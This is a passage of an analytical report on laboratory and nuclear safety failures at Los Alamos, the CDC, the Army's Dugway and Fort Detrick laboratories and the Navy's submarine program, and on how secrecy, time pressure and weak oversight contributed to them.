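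A private Japanese company with no military secrets made similar mistakes. In 1999 workers at its uranium fuel plant in Tokaimura put too much uranium in one container and caused a chain reaction that lasted about 20 hours. Two of them died, and the authorities told 310,000 people to stay indoors. Company officials admitted encouraging workers to take shortcuts to increase production. Like the manager at Los Alamos in 2006, they had thought a criticality accident was very unlikely. The US Navy's very secretive reactor program has a much better safety record than either the company or Los Alamos.

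Los Alamos has also had far fewer deaths than the Soviet programs, and no worker there has died in a criticality accident since Kelley. A defender of the laboratory could fairly say that safety margins absorbed the violations described in its many reports. George Anastas, a former president of the Health Physics Society who read dozens of the internal reports for the Center, disagreed and called them "a series of accidents waiting to happen." The 2013 halt suggests that the government had come to agree with him.

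### New pressure and a weaker Board

Congress decided in a 2015 defense law that Los Alamos should be able to make up to 20 cores a year by 2025 and 80 by 2027. By 2017 the lab had not made a usable one in at least six years. NNSA is now trying to speed up, and in August 2025 its acting head set up a team to improve core production. The team's charter included reducing some safety requirements and reconsidering criticality controls. The people reviewing these controls have a production target to meet, though a review isn't necessarily dangerous, since old controls can be needlessly strict.

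In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) accuse NNSA of cutting corners on safety to solve a problem that doesn't exist. They cite a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, which found that the plutonium in existing weapons is aging slowly and does not put the weapons' present performance in doubt. They note that NNSA at first withheld even the unclassified summary, which it released in the summer of 2026. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Explosive Cores for Nuclear Weapons Unnecessary, Scientists Say*, Spaulding adds that Los Alamos has moved to round-the-clock production and hired thousands of new and temporary workers. Both accounts are by an opponent of the program, so they are not independent evidence of corner-cutting.

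The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's inspectors at Los Alamos are a better source, and the lapses they describe are worrying but not dramatic. According to the *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026), workers in PF-4 left a furnace running unattended inside a glovebox on June 15, 2026, and came back to find it on fire. The fire went out by itself, and nobody was hurt. The same week, the inspectors reported that a small amount of nuclear material had been in non-standard containers outside the gloveboxes for several years.

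A week later, inspectors from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board identified the fire as the fourth preventable one in PF-4's gloveboxes since January 2023. Department standards call for automatic fire suppression, but most of the gloveboxes don't have it. Since about 2017, managers have relied instead on specialists to review the fire hazards of each job and recommend precautions. According to the inspectors, in three of the four cases, including the latest, the job had changed in a way that added new fire hazards and nobody had asked for another review.

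A serious fire could be much worse than these lapses. KUNM's *U.S. underestimates peril if Los Alamos were to leak plutonium, study says* (2026) reports on new research suggesting that an accident at the laboratory could kill more people than the federal government has estimated.

The Board is supposed to have five members and needs three for a quorum, which it lost in early 2025. Since October 2025 its only member has been Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, warned that the Board would have limited authority with one member. The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the Board could no longer issue formal recommendations, only advice. The department would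 then no longer have to answer it publicly. The staff have kept working, and Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, notes that the Board sent the department a report on PF-4 in October 2025.

The staff's bigger problem is getting information. In a July 2026 report to Congress, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) called its difficulties in getting access "the most significant in its history." The department had refused eight requests in six months. Some of the refusals withdrew access that the Board's staff had had for years, including access to a regular call in which NNSA's sites share safety problems and lessons. Officials said that the call was for NNSA and its contractors only, and that other material was internal or concerned decisions not yet made. Some of the meetings do mostly deal with non-nuclear buildings, as officials said, but that reason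 does not justify excluding the staff from a call about safety.

These refusals make it harder to dismiss secrecy as a cause. Los Alamos's earlier lapses happened while the Board had access to information and the department mostly cooperated with it. Now the department is withholding safety information from its official watchdog while production increases. Private groups are also having trouble getting information. *Santa Fe nonprofit sues Trump administration over withheld plutonium pit study* (Horwath, 2026) reports that Nuclear Watch New Mexico sued to obtain a government study of core production at Los Alamos and a second site in South Carolina.

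The department is also rewriting its nuclear safety rules, and the Board says it has not seen many of the drafts, including any revision of the rule that protects workers from radiation. In May 2026 the department added expiration dates to several of its regulations. It has granted permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety requirements to two facilities at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, and would not show the Board the technical reviews supporting the exemptions. The department's annual report on criticality safety was due on January 31, 2026, and the Board was still waiting for it in July.

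## The CDC laboratory accidents of 2014

Over four weeks in the summer of 2014, leaders of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) learned that one of its laboratories might have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax and that another had shipped a deadly bird flu virus by mistake. In the same weeks, a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room near Washington. Nobody fell ill in any of the three cases. The CDC is the main public health agency of the United States. It makes no weapons, is not under military command, and published detailed accounts of its serious mistakes within weeks. Its record that summer suggests that secrecy and military control are not the main causes of laboratory accidents.

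### Anthrax that staff believed was dead

The anthrax came from a laboratory in Atlanta that the CDC had set up in 1999 to help other laboratories prepare for bioterrorism. According to CDC (2014), the staff wanted to test a machine that might identify anthrax faster than existing methods. The machine was in a laboratory with less protection, so they had to kill the bacteria first. On June 5, 2014, a scientist prepared the samples with a procedure borrowed from another CDC team. That team had used it on a bacterium that, unlike anthrax, does not form tough spores, but the scientist assumed it would work anyway.

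Above all, the work lacked a written plan that someone senior had reviewed. The scientist was fairly new and had never used this procedure on dangerous pathogens. The laboratory had written rules for making sure that DNA samples were safe to move, but apparently none for other material, and the laboratories receiving the samples did not ask for written proof that the bacteria were dead. The supervisor had asked for dangerous strains in case harmless ones gave different results, although the machine, according to its manufacturer, could not tell strains of the same species apart. A literature search would have turned up a paper warning that the method did not reliably kill anthrax.

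The scientist tested whether anything had survived, but checked the results after 24 hours instead of the 48 the other team had recommended. Nothing had grown, so the samples left the high-containment laboratory. The scientist planned to sterilize and discard the test plates, but had trouble opening the sterilizer's door and put them back in the incubator. On June 13 a colleague came to dispose of them and found anthrax growing on one. CDC concluded that nobody would have discovered the mistake if the door had opened.

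Staff reported the growth immediately, but for the first week nobody at the CDC was clearly in charge of the response. Investigators struggled to work out who had been in the affected rooms, partly because people often followed colleagues through locked doors without swiping their own cards. Some scientists who worked nearby first heard about the accident when they saw people closing the laboratories.

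In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, CDC director Thomas Frieden told a House subcommittee that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 staff. By the end of June it had decided that about half of them could stop. Exposure was very unlikely, because the samples that left the laboratory had spent far longer in the chemicals than the one that later grew. Giving antibiotics to dozens of people who probably didn't need them was a much better mistake than the army's at Sverdlovsk, where it kept quiet while people who needed antibiotics went without them.

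The same laboratory had made nearly the same mistake in 2006, when it sent live anthrax to two other laboratories, believing it was dead. Afterwards it required the lead scientist's signature before anyone shipped DNA from dangerous bacteria. This precaution was too narrow, because the 2014 samples contained protein rather than DNA and nobody applied it to them. Secrecy cannot explain the failure, since the laboratory only had to learn from its own accident.

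### Fifty-one minutes in the flu laboratory

The bird flu accident happened earlier, but the agency's leaders took much longer to learn of it. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) traces it to January 17, 2014, when a scientist in the influenza division was growing several viruses. One was H9N2, which usually causes only mild disease in poultry. Two were strains of H5N1, which kills poultry and can be very dangerous to people. Some H5N1 got into the H9N2.

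The scientist described working through the viruses in a safe order and cleaning the equipment in between, which would have taken at least an hour and a half. But electronic door and freezer records, along with the sign-out sheet, showed that the scientist left the laboratory only 51 minutes after opening the freezer, and had taken a compulsory shower in that time. The scientist admitted rushing to get to a noon meeting. The division was also under pressure to produce data for a February World Health Organization (WHO) meeting on vaccines, for which it usually supplied half to three quarters of the data.

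The investigators could not establish exactly what went wrong because the scientist had kept no notes of the procedure and, six months later, could not remember the day. The team also had no approved written procedure for this work. Still, the door records make this better evidence of harm from hurry than most of the Soviet cases, which rely largely on people's recollections. The pressure came from a public health deadline and a staff meeting, so hurried staff evidently skip steps in laboratories without a military mission too.

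On March 12 the team sent some of the contaminated virus to a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) poultry research laboratory in Georgia. The CDC team had checked that the sample contained H9N2 but not whether it contained anything else. The USDA scientists gave it to chickens, and more of them died than H9N2 could explain. On May 23 they told the CDC team, which confirmed the contamination the same day.

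H5N1 is a select agent, a pathogen or toxin whose possession US law restricts and requires to be registered. Moving one without permission breaks the rules, but the team's leader did not tell a superior. The leader was first concerned that the CDC had wasted a colleague's time and resources. After realizing that the select agent rules might apply, the leader decided that no report was necessary because the virus had never left high-containment laboratories.

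A second CDC team had been using the same contaminated virus in experiments, including some on mice. The first team's leader did not inform the branch chief until June 23, when the second team asked about strange results. The division's director found out on July 2, and the regulators and the CDC's top managers found out on July 9, almost seven weeks after the call from the USDA. No people are known to have been exposed, and everyone who handled the virus had been working under conditions suitable for H5N1. That was partly luck, because the first team had also planned to send some of the virus to a children's research hospital.

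CDC did not think the team leader had deliberately hidden anything. The official guidance on what to report did not mention unauthorized transfers, and the required training included no similar case. The office responsible for select agent compliance on the main Atlanta campus had four people. Unlike Biopreparat, CDC had not banned accident reports, but the news still took a month to reach the next level of the hierarchy.

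### The smallpox in the cold room

On July 1, 2014, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist was clearing out a cold room on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Bethesda, Maryland, because the FDA's laboratories were moving. He found 12 cardboard boxes that were not his on a shelf in a corner. They held 327 sealed glass vials, six of which were labeled as smallpox. Some of the virus was still alive, according to Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH*.

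The WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and after that only two places were supposed to have the virus: the CDC and Vector, Biopreparat's old virus institute in Siberia. The vials in Bethesda dated from between 1946 and 1964, and FDA (2016) could not determine who had made them or how they had reached a building that opened in 1968. The FDA took over the laboratories there from the NIH in 1972. The scientist who found the boxes had used the cold room since 1992 and remembered that it was not empty when he arrived.

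Several laboratories shared the room and no one person was responsible for its contents, so everyone could assume that the boxes belonged to somebody else. The FDA had also missed two good opportunities to make a complete inventory of its laboratories, first when smallpox was eradicated and again in 2003, when the government began enforcing the select agent rules.

Once somebody opened the boxes, reporting took an afternoon. The scientist found the vials at about 12:30, and at 5:30 his managers called the NIH official responsible for select agents, who reached the FBI and the CDC's regulators within about an hour. The FDA criticized even this delay, and found that staff had broken the packaging rules when a manager put the boxes in a larger cardboard box and carried it to another building by hand. Investigators later found one damaged vial, which did not contain a pathogen. The CDC destroyed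 the smallpox in February 2015 while WHO officials watched.

### Closures and an outside verdict

The CDC closed its anthrax laboratory on June 16 and later its flu laboratory. On July 11 Frieden stopped all biological material from leaving the agency's high-containment laboratories. Each laboratory had to show that it had fixed its procedures before it could resume shipments. Frieden admitted to Congress that the agency had responded to earlier accidents one at a time without addressing the broader pattern.

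He also brought in outside advisers, who severely criticized the agency in CDC's *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee to the Director Concerning Laboratory Safety* (2015). They found that many employees regarded safety as separate from the agency's real work, and that safety was "not currently part of the CDC culture." Risk assessments of proposed experiments were inconsistent, and some experiments had none. Many scientists thought the safety office focused mainly on compliance and lacked expertise. People in the laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens gave the most negative answers in surveys and interviews about how the agency handled accidents.

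A significant share of the staff feared that reporting an accident would hurt them or the agency. The advisers noticed that everyone they interviewed about the flu case had worried about breaking the select agent rules, and nobody mentioned worrying that the virus might infect someone. The penalties had apparently led staff to think about violations rather than danger. The advisers wanted the agency to punish people only for failing to report. They also warned that the CDC "must not see itself as 'special'" and recommended that outside bodies inspect and accredit its laboratories.

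Sagan had seen a similar attitude in the US nuclear commands, but the CDC published its advisers' criticism. *Review panel finds CDC weak on lab safety*, an article from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP, reported that the agency generally agreed with the advisers but took about two months to post their report.

### Later mistakes and the newest figures

It is hard to tell how well the reforms worked. In December 2014, five months after the halt on shipments, CDC staff moved material that may have contained live Ebola virus to a laboratory with less protection. The agency monitored a technician for three weeks, and he or she did not fall ill. Frieden said he was "troubled," according to Schneider (2015) in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The mistake was much like the anthrax one, though an agency cannot change its culture in so short a time.

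Other laboratories made the same mistake. In 2015 it emerged that an Army laboratory had been shipping live anthrax for years, believing it was dead. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2016 that it had found 21 cases since 2003 in which American laboratories had failed to fully inactivate a dangerous pathogen. Regulators had initially identified only 10 of them, so official accident counts from those years are probably too low.

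Those regulators are the Federal Select Agent Program, which began in 2003. Organizations must register with it to keep select agents, and it can inspect them and suspend or revoke their registration. In its latest annual report, for 2024, the program counted 230 registered organizations, 13 percent of them federal. They and other laboratories reported nine losses of select agents, no thefts and 273 "releases," which include needle pricks, spills and torn gloves. None of the releases made anyone ill.

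Of the 273 reports, 190 came from unregistered organizations. Many were probably hospital and diagnostic laboratories that learned only afterwards what was in a patient's sample. Registered organizations reported the other 83, and 69 of their staff received medical checks or treatment. Most of the nine losses turned out to be record-keeping errors. Two other cases involved select agents found outside registered rooms or missing from the inventory, a milder version of what happened in Bethesda.

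The program also says that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died, and no member of the public has fallen ill, because of work with select agents in a regulated laboratory. That is a good record over two decades and thousands of workers, but it doesn't show that the CDC's reforms succeeded. The record was just as clean before 2014, and the annual figures for releases don't separate out the CDC's laboratories. Even a rise in reports would be ambiguous because, as Frieden told Congress, it might mean that staff had become more willing to admit mistakes. As director, though, he also had an interest in offering that explanation in advance.

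GAO has since found a different weakness. Its *Public Health Preparedness*, released in October 2026, covers the biosecurity risks of how federal agencies dispose of old laboratory equipment. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment*, agencies sold export-controlled equipment to apparent resellers between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. The committee's chairman warned that terrorists or hostile states could have acquired it, but he did not say that any had.

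### The CDC as its own regulator

The CDC and the USDA jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates laboratories at both agencies. A CDC official who finds serious violations at a CDC laboratory embarrasses their own employer. Finding that the rules were unclear is also awkward, because the CDC helped write them. In the flu case, the guidance that omitted unauthorized transfers came partly from the program.

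In June 2014 the CDC let the USDA take over the anthrax investigation "to avoid potential conflicts of interest" (Lincoln Daily News, 2014). USDA inspectors spent two weeks on it and supported the order closing the laboratory. This arrangement was sensible for anthrax but less reassuring for the flu accident, which the USDA also investigated, because one of the USDA's own laboratories had received the virus and apparently had no plans to report it either. The inspectors and the poultry scientists at that laboratory worked for different agencies within the department, but having one organization inspect another is a weak substitute for an outside investigation when both have something to lose.

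GAO concluded in 2017 that the Federal Select Agent Program was not structurally separate from all the laboratories it oversaw and had never formally assessed the risks of this arrangement. The program lists an October 2015 review of the CDC's regulatory division, but the CDC carried out that review itself.

There is a case for the existing setup. Few people know how to handle these pathogens safely, and many of them work at the CDC or the USDA. A separate regulator would have to hire from the same small group, at least at first. Its inspectors would also lack the easy contact with scientists that helps current inspectors understand what they are looking at.

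Unlike the safety board that oversees Los Alamos, the Select Agent Program can close a laboratory, but it is not independent of some of the laboratories it might need to close. In 2024 it did not suspend or revoke any registrations. That could mean laboratories were behaving well, as the program believes, or that the program was reluctant to use its strongest powers.

### The 2025 executive order

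The program covers only listed pathogens and toxins. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) found that no overarching federal law provided enforceable penalties for unsafe biological research outside the program. A mix of narrower laws, guidance and self-governance covered the rest. A revised list of select agents took effect in January 2025, but the White House made the larger change.

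On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety and security of biological research, aimed mainly at "dangerous gain-of-function research," which can make a pathogen deadlier or better at spreading. The order told agencies to stop funding such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until the government had written a new policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal funding for life sciences research for up to five years. CIDRAP reported these changes in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

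The threat of losing funding gives universities a strong reason to take the rules seriously. It may also make their scientists more afraid to report mistakes, which was already a problem at the CDC. The order would not have prevented any of the three events of 2014, because nobody involved was trying to make a pathogen more dangerous. One happened while staff were testing a faster way to identify anthrax, another while staff were preparing for a vaccine meeting, and the third involved old boxes left on a shelf.

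## US Army biodefense laboratories: Dugway and Fort Detrick

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons program, whose main research center was Fort Detrick, an Army base in Frederick, Maryland. He went there on October 18, 1971, to announce that scientists would use its laboratories for cancer research. In *Remarks Announcing the Conversion of Fort Detrick, Maryland, to a Center for Cancer Research*, Nixon (1971) recalled that until two years earlier nobody could enter the area without a top secret clearance. He said that scientists from any country, including the Soviet Union, could now come and see the work. Over the next few years the Soviet Union secretly built up Biopreparat.

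Fort Detrick is therefore a case of military drift in reverse, and it happened quickly. Giving up biological weapons was fairly easy for a country that also had nuclear ones, and local politics helped. Senator Charles Mathias of Maryland had written to Nixon proposing the conversion, and his letter appeared in the Congressional Record in March 1971 with letters of support from leading cancer specialists, according to the Cancer History Project's *Proposal to Convert Fort Detrick to a Cancer Research Facility* (2021). Nixon acknowledged in his speech that the state's politicians had wanted to save the jobs at the base.

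The Army stayed at Fort Detrick after the offensive program ended, and it still kept dangerous pathogens there. The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, set up in 1969, still works at the base on vaccines, drugs and tests for diseases that an enemy might use as weapons.

### The secret projects disclosed in 2001

On September 4, 2001, the New York Times revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. A Pentagon agency had set up a small production plant in Nevada with equipment anyone could buy, to see whether terrorists could do the same without being noticed. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

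Critics thought this work came too close to an offensive program. The bomb was the hardest project to defend, because the Biological Weapons Convention's exception for protective work covers pathogens but not weapons. The United States had also left the projects out of the annual declarations that treaty members exchange to reassure one another. Only weeks earlier, it had rejected a draft agreement on inspections. American officials would surely have been alarmed to discover another country secretly testing germ bombs.

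The Bush administration replied that all three projects were defensive and legal. It argued that nobody can prepare for a weapon without knowing how it behaves. The model bomb lacked parts that a real one would need, and the CIA tested it without live pathogens. The Nevada plant made only harmless bacteria. The treaty bans equipment designed for "hostile purposes," and the government said it had none.

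That defense is plausible, and no evidence has emerged that the United States was rebuilding an arsenal. But the defense depends on what the builders intended, which outsiders could not check. The American claim that the work was defensive was probably true, but Biopreparat's staff had falsely said much the same to inquisitive officials.

### The anthrax letters

A few weeks after the Times story, somebody mailed anthrax to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI and the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the Army's institute, had acted alone, and they closed the case in 2010. Ivins had killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

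Investigators relied partly on genetic evidence matching the anthrax in the letters to a flask that Ivins controlled. In 2011 a National Academies committee that had reviewed the science at the FBI's request found this link weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it, and the committee thought that science alone could not settle where the anthrax came from. It did not consider whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI answered that it had never relied on the science alone, and pointed to other evidence such as Ivins's unusual late hours in the laboratory before the mailings. There is still reason for caution, because the FBI had earlier pursued another former scientist from the institute, Steven Hatfill, and the government later paid him a settlement worth almost $6 million.

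If the FBI was right, this was a crime, not an accident, and most safety measures would not have prevented it. According to the National Academies, laboratory guidelines had long focused on keeping microbes inside the building, and after the letters much of the attention shifted to who should have access to the microbes. Ivins was authorized to be there. A secret program can vet its staff, but it also gives a few trusted people access to very dangerous material, with few outsiders to notice if one of those people becomes a danger.

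USAMRIID could not have relied on its inventory to detect a theft, because the inventory would not have shown the loss of a vial that had never been recorded. In February 2009 its commander halted work with select agents because the laboratories held stocks that were not listed in the inventory, as the Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research* reported at the time. The count that followed found more than 9,000 unrecorded vials.

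### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, in the desert southwest of Salt Lake City, tests defenses against chemical and biological weapons. It also supplied other laboratories with dead anthrax for developing detectors and diagnostic tests. Dead spores keep their outer structure, so laboratories can test detectors on them without putting anyone at risk.

On May 22, 2015, a private company told the CDC that it had found live spores in one of these samples. Burns (2016), in *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*, identifies the company as a commercial laboratory in Maryland. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), Dugway had prepared 86 lots for this program between 2004 and 2015 and certified every one as dead. After the company's report, the Army retested the 33 lots that remained and found live spores in 17 of them.

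Samples from those 17 lots had reached 194 laboratories in all 50 states, Washington, DC, three US territories and nine foreign countries. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) counts 575 shipments. These figures may be too low, because nobody could retest the 53 lots that were gone, and about half of the surviving lots had failed retesting. The concentrations of live spores were low, and nobody fell ill. Thirty-one people took antibiotics as a precaution.

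Three other military laboratories also made dead anthrax. In July 2015 a Pentagon official, Christian Hassell, told a House subcommittee that the four laboratories had produced 149 batches since 2003 and had retested the 96 still available. All 17 bad batches came from Dugway, while the other three laboratories had about 60 clean batches between them. Military control cannot explain that difference, because all four laboratories belonged to the same armed forces and worked with the same pathogen. However, in testimony printed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016), Hassell agreed that all four had been working outside the conditions that experiments had validated. He wondered whether people had moved outside those conditions gradually, which would be an example of normalization of deviance.

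### How the mistake lasted so long

Dugway tested each lot before certifying it, but the test missed the surviving spores. Daniel Sosin of the CDC told the same hearing that the agency did not know whether staff had done the test badly or whether nobody understood spores well enough for it to be reliable. The Army's investigators suggested that damaged spores might have recovered in storage. They also complained that the law was impossible to comply with. A single live spore made a sample a select agent, but the only way to be certain that a batch contained none was to use up the whole batch in testing.

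The complaint about the rules is fair, but Dugway had plenty of warning. Its records showed that about a fifth of its attempts to kill anthrax had failed at first, according to Army Times' *Egregious safety failures at Army lab led to anthrax mistakes* (2016). Staff routinely treated those batches again and carried on. Sosin thought they should have realized that their method left too little margin for error.

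A very similar accident had happened in 2007, when a Dugway worker who was checking a batch saw anthrax growing in one tube, threw that tube away and certified the rest as dead. The batch went to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, where staff found live bacteria. Regulators considered the violation serious enough for a $500,000 fine but did not impose one because Dugway belonged to the government. Dugway later broke the rules again with shipments of botulinum toxin. Gregory Demske, a lawyer for the inspector general who handled such cases, told the subcommittee that fining a federal laboratory would only move money from one part of the government to another. His office sent Dugway a letter after each case.

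A private laboratory could have faced a real penalty, so state ownership did weaken enforcement here, though it is hard to say by how much. By July 2015 the inspector general had imposed only 20 penalties in the program's history, totaling $2.4 million, and the average of $120,000 would not worry a large company. The CDC could also suspend any laboratory's registration, whoever owned it. It suspended Dugway's in August 2015, after the Army's investigators found contamination in places that should have had none.

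Inspectors had visited every two or three years without discovering the problem. The visits were announced, and laboratories tended to cut back their work with select agents beforehand. Inspectors looked at the written procedures and the condition of the rooms, but did not review how staff produced the dead anthrax. A customer eventually caught the mistake by running its own test. Dugway had spread the danger across the country by sending its product to outsiders, but this also gave someone outside the Army a chance to notice the mistake.

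### Who took the blame

The Army's account became harsher over the year. Its chief of staff at first said he saw no human error, according to the headline of Scientific American's *No Human Error Seen in Anthrax Mishap, U.S. Army Chief Says*. The Pentagon's first review, in July, found that staff appeared to have followed their own procedures, and it blamed those procedures (Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015)). It singled out no individuals, although Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work called the shipments "a massive institutional failure," according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*.

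In December 2015 a second group of investigators, under Major General Paul Ostrowski, described a "culture of complacency" that went back to at least 2008. Some staff had manipulated the certificates used to confirm that anthrax was dead. The biosafety officer was not qualified for the job. Leaders had played down accidents in their reports to headquarters and blamed outsiders. The investigators also watched 90 days of security video. In one recording, made after the scandal broke, a technician drops a dish on the floor, picks it up and keeps working without reporting it.

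Twelve people faced possible discipline: five leaders, four people with oversight duties and three technicians. The report criticized William King most harshly, accusing him of having "repeatedly deflected blame." King had commanded Dugway as a colonel from 2009 to 2011 and had since become a brigadier general. In one case, he emailed his superiors to play down the toxin shipments, which regulators considered serious.

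In November 2016 the Army reprimanded King, which effectively ended his career. It also disciplined another soldier, and nine civilians lost rank, pay or supervisory duties (Air Force Times' *Army reprimands general over anthrax debacle* (2016)). Sagan expected organizations to blame low-level operators, but the Army did not do that. However, it acted only after a public scandal, and five years after King had left Dugway with a record good enough for promotion. The investigators did not conclude that anyone's misconduct had caused the shipments. The gaps in the science were so large that even careful staff might have shipped live anthrax.

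Secrecy and mission urgency explain little of this. Dugway was short of staff, and people had taken on extra duties, but the investigators did not describe a rush to meet a deadline. They rejected one witness's claim that the military's laboratories would not share information because they were competing for money. They thought a bigger problem was that the laboratories reported to four separate chains of command. Marcia Crosse of GAO told Congress that the laboratories used four different methods to kill anthrax and that people in different chains of command did not talk to one another.

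The Army stopped Dugway from supplying other laboratories and put its biological work under the Edgewood center in Maryland. By March 2018 the Pentagon had carried out 18 of the investigation's 35 recommendations and was working on the rest, but GAO found that the Pentagon had no way to measure whether any of them worked. GAO also worried that Edgewood, which develops defensive equipment, now ran the laboratory that tests such equipment, without clear rules to keep the two jobs separate.

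### The 2019 suspension at Fort Detrick

The Army's institute at Fort Detrick ran into trouble because of its wastewater system. In May 2018 the steam plant that sterilized the wastewater flooded and failed, and the institute switched to a chemical system. A spokeswoman said the new system had made working in the laboratories much more complicated (Myers, 2019, *The CDC shut down an Army lab that's working on an Ebola vaccine*). CDC inspectors found violations in June 2019, and on July 18 the CDC suspended the institute's registration, which stopped all its work with select agents, including research on an Ebola vaccine.

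The Army said that nobody's health had been at risk. The CDC at first declined to explain its decision, citing national security. But ABC7, a television station, later obtained inspection documents that do not fit the Army's account. They describe a worker who several times leaned into a room without breathing protection while colleagues examined an infected animal. The CDC classed this as an airborne exposure to a select agent. Elsewhere, staff had propped open a door while moving large amounts of hazardous waste, which could have let contaminated air reach people without masks. The inspectors concluded that the institute had "systematically failed" to implement its safety procedures.

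Some of these lapses had nothing to do with the wastewater. Secrecy allowed the Army to present the suspension as mainly an equipment problem, though it did not cause the lapses. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland complained that he had learned of the suspension from the press weeks later, according to Military Times' *Senator asking questions about Army lab shutdown* (2019).

Reopening took about eight months. In November 2019 the CDC allowed a few studies to resume in specified laboratories with retrained staff. The institute's commander called this a "crawl, walk and run" approach (WFMD, *USAMRIID To Resume Partial Research At Its Labs*). Army leaders and the CDC had to approve each set of studies, and CDC inspectors returned repeatedly. The CDC restored the full registration in a letter dated March 27, 2020 (U.S. Army, 2020).

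By then the coronavirus pandemic had begun, and politicians wanted the institute working. Maryland Democrats said they had "fought hard" to get it the resources to win the CDC's approval (Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020)). The timing is less suspicious than it looks. The CDC had been loosening the restrictions since November, and coronavirus research did not need the approval because the new virus was not a select agent.

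This was much stronger oversight than Los Alamos has. A civilian agency with no stake in the Army's research closed one of the military's most important laboratories and kept it restricted until the work improved. The CDC was not completely separate from the institute, since it had hired Samuel Edwin, who had managed the institute's compliance with the federal rules. Edwin told the journalist Alison Young that CDC inspectors had visited the steam plant every year and seen no problems (KFF Health News' *Did a Military Lab Spill Anthrax Into Public Waterways?*). As at Dugway, regular inspections had missed a weakness that later became serious.

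### The 2025 halt at the NIH laboratory

The NIH runs its own high-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, the Integrated Research Facility, where civilian scientists study Ebola and other deadly viruses. On April 29, 2025, the NIH told staff to stop all experiments, and it put the director on leave. Officials attributed the shutdown to misconduct by contract staff, which they said had damaged the laboratory's safety culture. They gave no date for reopening. According to Fox News, one worker had poked a hole in a colleague's protective equipment during a personal quarrel.

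If that report is right, the danger again came from someone who was allowed in the laboratory, as the FBI believed it had in 2001. This time the laboratory was civilian, and its neighbors on the base had no part in running it.

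## The US Navy's submarine and reactor safety programs

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion program is a state-run military program that keeps most of its technical requirements classified. Its record suggests that these conditions don't make accidents inevitable. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), American warships had traveled more than 177 million miles on nuclear power by December 2024, and the program's reactors had run for a combined 7,600 years or more. The Navy says none of these reactors has ever had an accident.

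Several organizations share responsibility for the safety of a nuclear submarine. SUBSAFE, which the Navy created after a disaster, tries to make sure that the submarine stays watertight and can resurface if it floods. Naval Reactors, which Admiral Hyman Rickover founded in 1948 and ran for 34 years, is responsible for the reactor.

### The loss of Thresher

On April 10, 1963, USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States. All 129 people aboard died, including 17 civilians. Thresher was the first submarine of a new class and had just left a shipyard.

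Nobody knows exactly what happened to Thresher. Sullivan (2003), then in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements, gave Congress the Navy's reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. About 3,000 of the ship's brazed pipe joints had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. Shipyard workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, as many as they could without delaying the ship. Fourteen percent of those tested were below standard. If the rest were as bad, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 substandard joints.

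The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room, and that the crew could not reach the equipment to stop the leak. Spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew could still try to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes.

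The loss of Thresher is close to the kind of accident Perrow described, in which one failure sets off another faster than anyone can intervene. Haste also played a part. One in seven of the tested joints was bad, which was a good reason to test the rest, even if that delayed the ship. The Navy doesn't count Thresher as a reactor accident, which is reasonable because the reactor only shut down. But this means the Navy's perfect reactor record leaves out a loss of power that helped sink a submarine.

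The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, and it set up SUBSAFE in June, less than two months after the sinking. Congress's atomic energy committee questioned the Navy about the loss that summer and again in 1964.

### Submarine losses and the case of Scorpion

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, an average of one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank southwest of the Azores in May 1968 with 99 people aboard. Thresher and Scorpion are still the only American nuclear submarines lost at sea, according to *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026).

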